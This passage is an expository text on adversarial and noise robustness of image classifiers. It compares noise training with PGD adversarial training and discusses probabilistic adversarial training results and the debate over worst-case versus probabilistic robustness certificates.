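Networks trained on noise also lose less of their stability on new images than PGD-trained networks do. The share of predictions that survive noise within the original range was 4.8 percentage points lower on test images than on training images after noise training, and 11.4 points lower after PGD training. The PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack fell by 25 points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the worst-case loss, which changes less smoothly than the average loss as the weights change.

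### Why the benefit runs mostly one way

A linear classifier explains most of this pattern. Suppose its 3,072 weights have equal size and uniform noise changes each coordinate by up to 8/255. An image at a Euclidean distance of about 0.067 from the decision boundary keeps its label under 99.99% of the noise draws. An attacker who may change each coordinate by the same 8/255 can move the image by 1.74, 26 times as far.

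Once the boundary is 0.067 away, moving it further barely reduces the average loss under noise. Noise training can therefore succeed completely and still leave an error close enough to the image for an attacker to reach easily. Adversarial training aims for a distance of 1.74, which would protect the image from random noise much larger than 8/255. Even when it falls well short of that distance, it can leave the boundary further away than is needed to protect against the noise.

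Noise training does help against attackers when the operator uses randomised smoothing instead of running the network once.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it discards information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that a feature is useful to a robust classifier only if it remains predictive after every permitted perturbation. Suppose that each of 784 pixels is on average 0.02 brighter than grey in one class and 0.02 darker in the other, with an independent standard deviation of 0.2. A single pixel is almost useless for identifying the class, but the sum of all 784 identifies it 99.7% of the time. Uniform noise of up to 8/255, or 0.031, barely changes this accuracy because it averages out across the pixels. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.031 toward the other class reverses the average difference and cuts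 accuracy to about 6%. Adversarial training would therefore have to discard these pixels, which noise training can still use.

### A 2026 attempt to combine the two

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, modify adversarial training to improve stability under noise. They prove a lower bound on the probability that a prediction survives noise, expressed as a distance between two distributions. One describes the noise, and the other favours inputs on which the network has a high loss. Substituting the definitions shows that the bound is equivalent to

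failure probability ≤ E[ℓ(x + n, y)] / (smallest loss of any misclassified input).

This bound follows from Markov's inequality. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, because the network gives the correct label a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.0069 under noise would therefore guarantee η = 0.01. Noise training already improves the bound because it reduces the average loss under noise.

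The algorithm itself is closer to adversarial training. It creates harmful examples by combining random steps with steps that raise the loss, and penalises distance from the clean image. It then gives less weight to examples with a high loss. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns include only images that the model classifies correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Survives noise of scale 0.1 | Survives noise of scale 0.2 | Accuracy under PGD attack |
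|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 49.82% | 16.36% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.00% | 95.26% | 77.03% | 45.80% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.44% | 95.53% | 80.62% | 32.53% |

The new method gains 0.3 to 3.6 points under noise but loses 13 points under attack, so the two kinds of robustness can conflict even among networks trained on harmful examples. The theory leads to the same objective as ordinary noise training, but the comparison leaves that method out.

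Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir credit the weights with part of the improvement. On one CIFAR-100 network, removing them lowered the score at the largest noise from 67.12% to 63.98%. But at their example setting, an image with a loss of 5 has 99.5% as much weight as an image with no loss. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain a drop of three percentage points, so chance variation between training runs may be responsible.

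### Random failures or deliberate ones

Researchers disagree about which guarantee operators need, and the choice of training method depends on it. Supporters of probabilistic guarantees hold that most disturbances during use are not attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that many applications only need to keep the risk of an error below an acceptable level. Training for a worst-case guarantee can also greatly reduce clean accuracy. In the 2026 verification competition, the CIFAR-10 network trained for a certified radius of 8/255 had 57% clean accuracy, compared with 94% after noise training in *PRBench*.

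The main reply is that an attacker can choose the rare perturbation that causes a failure. Even an attacker who cannot choose the noise may be able to try many times. If each reading of a sign has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, someone who photographs the sign 10,000 times, with new sensor noise each time, has a 63% chance of at least one wrong reading.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends worst-case certificates on several grounds. The paper regards stability in a small norm ball as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, because a perturbation that people cannot see should not change a prediction. It also argues that certificates end the cycle of proposing defences and breaking them with stronger attacks. A better attack may lower an accuracy estimate obtained with AutoAttack, but a valid certificate already covers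 that attack.

They prove that if the correct label never changes within the ball, a network's certified accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy under any perturbation in the ball. The perturbation may be random and follow any distribution, including one that depends on the image. A worst-case certificate therefore remains valid when the engineer has overlooked a correlation between pixels, as long as the noise stays inside the ball.

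Mangal and colleagues also dispute that robustness must reduce accuracy. If inputs from different classes are always at least 2ε apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to every perturbation of size ε. They cite evidence that standard image data sets meet this condition. The 784 weak pixels don't meet it, because their two classes overlap. Leino proved in 2023 that when classes are separated, there is also a classifier whose exact robust radius can be calculated from its margin and Lipschitz constant. Nobody knows how to train such a classifier reliably, and it may need a much larger network. The 2026 competition results suggest that the loss of accuracy remains large in practice, even if it isn't inevitable.

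Critics of the norm ball object that it describes real attackers poorly. It includes changes to every pixel, which real attackers often cannot make, but excludes rotating the image or sticking a patch on a sign. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge both objections but reply that nobody can formally define every change that preserves an image's meaning, and that methods developed for norm balls also help with other changes, such as rotation.

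### Whether a worst-case certificate provides security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even worst-case certificates do not yet make a model secure. A certificate does not show that the prediction is right, or that the input is untouched, since an attacked image can have one too. Even a classifier that gives every image the same label has a certificate for every image.

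This appears to contradict Mangal and colleagues, who proved that an input with a certificate is not an adversarial example. Their proof holds only if the attacker stays within the certified radius, and Cullen and colleagues agree that the guarantee works in that case. Suppose that an input is a single number, the decision boundary is at 5, the clean input is 4 and the certified radius is 0.5. The nearest point that is both misclassified and certified is 5.5, which an attacker who can move the input by at most 0.5 cannot reach. An attacker who moves the input to 6 gets a wrong prediction with a valid certificate.

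Some researchers doubt that attackers will stay within the certified region. Certified radii are often too small to rule out invisible perturbations, and an attacker can use a different norm. For instance, on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of 0.0013, a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. An attacker who changes every pixel by one level therefore leaves the certified region. Publishing the radius can also help attackers by showing them which region they need not search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

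Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is still better than none, but worry that the word "certified" will lead operators to neglect other protections. They do not measure how operators respond to certificates, and call for research on this. They answer the objection that researchers write for experts, who understand the assumptions, by arguing that certificates will also reach managers and customers who may not know the limits.

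Some of these objections matter less for random noise, such as camera sensor noise, because no attacker is searching for weak points, switching norms or using a published radius to plan the next attack. But probabilistic certificates carry the same risk of misunderstanding. A buyer could take "99.99% robust" to mean that 99.99% of attacks will fail.
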